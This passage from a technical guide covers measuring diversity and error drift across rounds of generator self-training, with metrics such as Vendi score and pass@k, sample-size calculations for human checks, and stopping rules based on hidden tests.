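Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ × log λ)

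For two pictures with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 2 if the pictures have nothing in common, 1.75 if s is 0.5, and 1 if they are identical. The score depends on what counts as similar. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) found that the score matched people's judgments of which set was more varied about 65% of the time, and 80% when the difference was large.

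**Precision and recall** compare generated pictures with real ones. According to *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019), precision is the chance that a generated picture falls within the range of the real ones, and recall is the chance that a real picture falls within the range of the generated ones. The usual method estimates each range by drawing a sphere around every picture, large enough to reach its near neighbours. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) notes that an outlier gets a huge sphere, which can inflate both measures. It proposes coverage, the share of real pictures with a generated one nearby. But as *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) notes, a few generated pictures can cover a crowded region, so coverage can miss changes in the proportions of different kinds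 of picture.

The frog example shows why proportions matter. Suppose photographs and watercolours start out equally common, and selection leaves eight photographs for every watercolour. Suppose also that two pictures count as identical if they share a style and as having nothing in common otherwise.

| Measure | Equally common | Eight photographs per watercolour |
|---|---|---|
| Class entropy | 1.00 | 0.50 |
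| Average pairwise distance | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Vendi score | 2.00 | 1.42 |
| Recall | 100% | 100% |

Because both styles are still present, recall doesn't change. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, found a similar weakness in recall using simulated data. Recall responded properly when nine of ten groups disappeared one after another, but not when all nine shrank together, which is closer to what selection does. Every fidelity and diversity metric they tested failed many of their checks. They advise against using any of these metrics to judge a generator's quality in absolute terms.

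Comparisons between rounds are safer, provided the developer keeps the prompts, features and number of pictures fixed. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (Ospanov and Farnia, 2024) found that the Vendi score was still rising at 20,000 pictures with one common similarity function but had nearly settled by 5,000 with another. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) describes variants of the score. Some are more sensitive to duplicates and others to rare items, which would suit a developer worried that watercolours are disappearing.

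People also judge variety more accurately when the question names the feature to compare. Albuquerque and colleagues asked experts which of two sets of eight pictures was more varied. The experts were right 26.7% of the time when nobody told them which feature to consider, 53.3% when the question named it, and 77.9% when they also counted the variants first.

For written answers, the usual measure is **pass@k**, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If c of n sampled answers are correct, Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, gives the standard estimate:

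pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 20, pass@10 is 76%. As *LUMOS* (2026) notes, pass@k does not show whether the correct answers differ. Pass@k can also reward guessing, since ten random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 94% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out multiple-choice tests for this reason.

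*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) proposes counting the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. Suppose one model solves every problem half of the time, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Pass@10 is 99.9% for the first and 50% for the second. If a problem counts only when at least 80% of attempts succeed, the first scores 0% and the second 50%. The first model is more useful for another round of sampling because it can supply correct answers to every problem.

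### How many outputs people need to check

If people check 200 randomly chosen kept pictures and find 12 errors, the observed error rate is 6%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3.5% to 10%. So the sample can't show whether the kept set meets a 5% limit.

Detecting a change takes more. In the earlier example of an error that the judge misses, the share of five-legged frogs rose from 5% in the first batch to 9.4% of the kept set in round 4. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two error rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each sample needs about

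n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

pictures. For 5% and 9.4%, that is roughly 540 per round. Comparing round 4 with the kept set from round 1, where the share was already 7.6%, would take about 3,800 from each, and comparing it with round 3 would take more than 50,000. Each round should therefore be compared with the starting generator, because a slow drift is almost invisible from one round to the next.

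Prompts that provoke the error reduce the number of pictures needed. If close-ups made the extra leg four times as common, the rates would be 20% and 37.6%, and about 100 pictures per round would be enough. The result would apply only to close-ups, but it would show that the error was spreading.

These figures are valid only if the pictures are independent, and pictures from the same prompt are not. If 200 pictures come from 50 prompts, and errors within a prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the sample gives about as much information as 105 independent pictures. The interval for 12 errors widens to roughly 3% to 12%. The simplest solution is to check one picture per prompt. In their earlier study, Asaria and colleagues had 262 pairs from 60 objects, so they calculated their main intervals by resampling objects instead of pairs.

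Checking several error types after every round also makes a false alarm more likely. Five error types over four rounds make 20 comparisons, and if these are independent and each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A developer should choose one or two error types in advance as grounds for stopping and confirm any other apparent increase on a fresh sample.

A small sample can show the direction of a change if the result is consistent. Huang and colleagues had two versions of a driving model steer a real van through a curve, without telling the safety driver which version was in use. The retrained version got further in all six pairs of drives, which would happen once in 64 tries if the two versions were equally good. But six pairs were too few to estimate the size of the improvement, and neither version completed the curve.

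### What to record after each round

After every round, a developer should save the generator, the kept outputs and the exact instructions to the judge. Five other records let the developer compare the rounds.

| Record | How to keep it comparable |
|---|---|
| Pass rate by prompt difficulty | Group the prompts once, by the starting generator's success rate |
| Scores from a judge of another family | Use prompts outside the training set, show pairs in both orders, and count reversals separately |
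| Errors by type, checked by people | Sample both kept and unfiltered outputs, and hide which round they came from |
| Diversity at fixed prompts | Keep the sample size and features the same, and measure correct outputs separately |
| Abilities outside the task | Run the same general tests every time |

People need to check the unfiltered outputs to see whether the generator has improved, and the kept ones to see what it will learn next.

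Grouping prompts by difficulty can reveal losses that an average hides. In Zhou's study of language models trained by reinforcement learning on math problems, accuracy on a single attempt could rise while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. The losses were concentrated on problems that the starting model solved in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Zhou sorted the problems by difficulty using different attempts from those used to score the starting model. Otherwise, problems that looked hard only because of bad luck would seem to get easier even without training.

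### When to stop

The safest default is to keep the old generator unless a test shows that the new one is better. Huang and colleagues replayed their driving runs under several decision rules. Choosing the round with the highest score from the loop's own judge kept eight models that were worse than their predecessors, while the rules that used the hidden test kept none.

Their own rule compares the old and new models one condition at a time. After each comparison, it updates an interval for the average difference that stays valid however often the developer checks it. The new model replaces the old one as soon as the whole interval is above zero. If the interval falls below zero, or the testing budget runs out first, the old model stays. On 76 pairs of driving models with known differences, this rule accepted 11 of 12 real improvements and none of 59 losses. An ordinary statistical test,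 checked repeatedly as results came in, accepted 5.9% of candidates with no real gain, despite a nominal error rate of 2.5%.

With a rule this cautious, small improvements may never pass. In a driving loop designed to improve, the rule left undecided all 21 candidates whose gains were 0.017 or less. The loop still finished with a score of 0.674 under this rule, up from 0.638. It reached only 0.649 with its own judge, which rejected most of the real gains. In the robot loop, the classifier did about as well as the hidden test, with final gains of 21 and 18 percentage points respectively. A hidden test therefore mainly protects against a bad judge.

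The records suggest the following rules for image generators and models that write answers. The developer should set the numerical limits before the first round, so that they aren't chosen to favour a particular result.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises, but another judge and people find no gain on new prompts | Adaptation to the judge or to the training prompts | Stop and return to the last generator that people found better |
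| One type of error is clearly more common than at the start | The judge misses it | Stop, go back a round or more, and add a check for that error |
| The pass rate rises on easy prompts and falls on hard ones | Easy prompts dominate the training set | Rebalance once, and stop if the hard prompts don't recover |
| The judge's choice changes with the order for most pairs | The candidates are too similar for it to rank | Stop selecting by preference, and use only the correctness filter |
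| Correct outputs lose more variety than the limit allows | Drift towards the judge's taste | Go back, then add reference data or use several judges in turn |
| A general ability falls below its limit | The training set is too narrow | Go back and add general data |
| Any gain is too small to detect within the budget | The loop has run out of useful errors to remove | Keep the old generator and end the run |

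A hidden test loses its value if the developer uses it to choose between many versions, because the choice then favours versions that happen to do well on those prompts. Huang and colleagues drew a separate set of starting positions for each robot round. A developer with fewer test prompts can at least set some aside until the run ends, then use them once to compare the chosen generator with the original.
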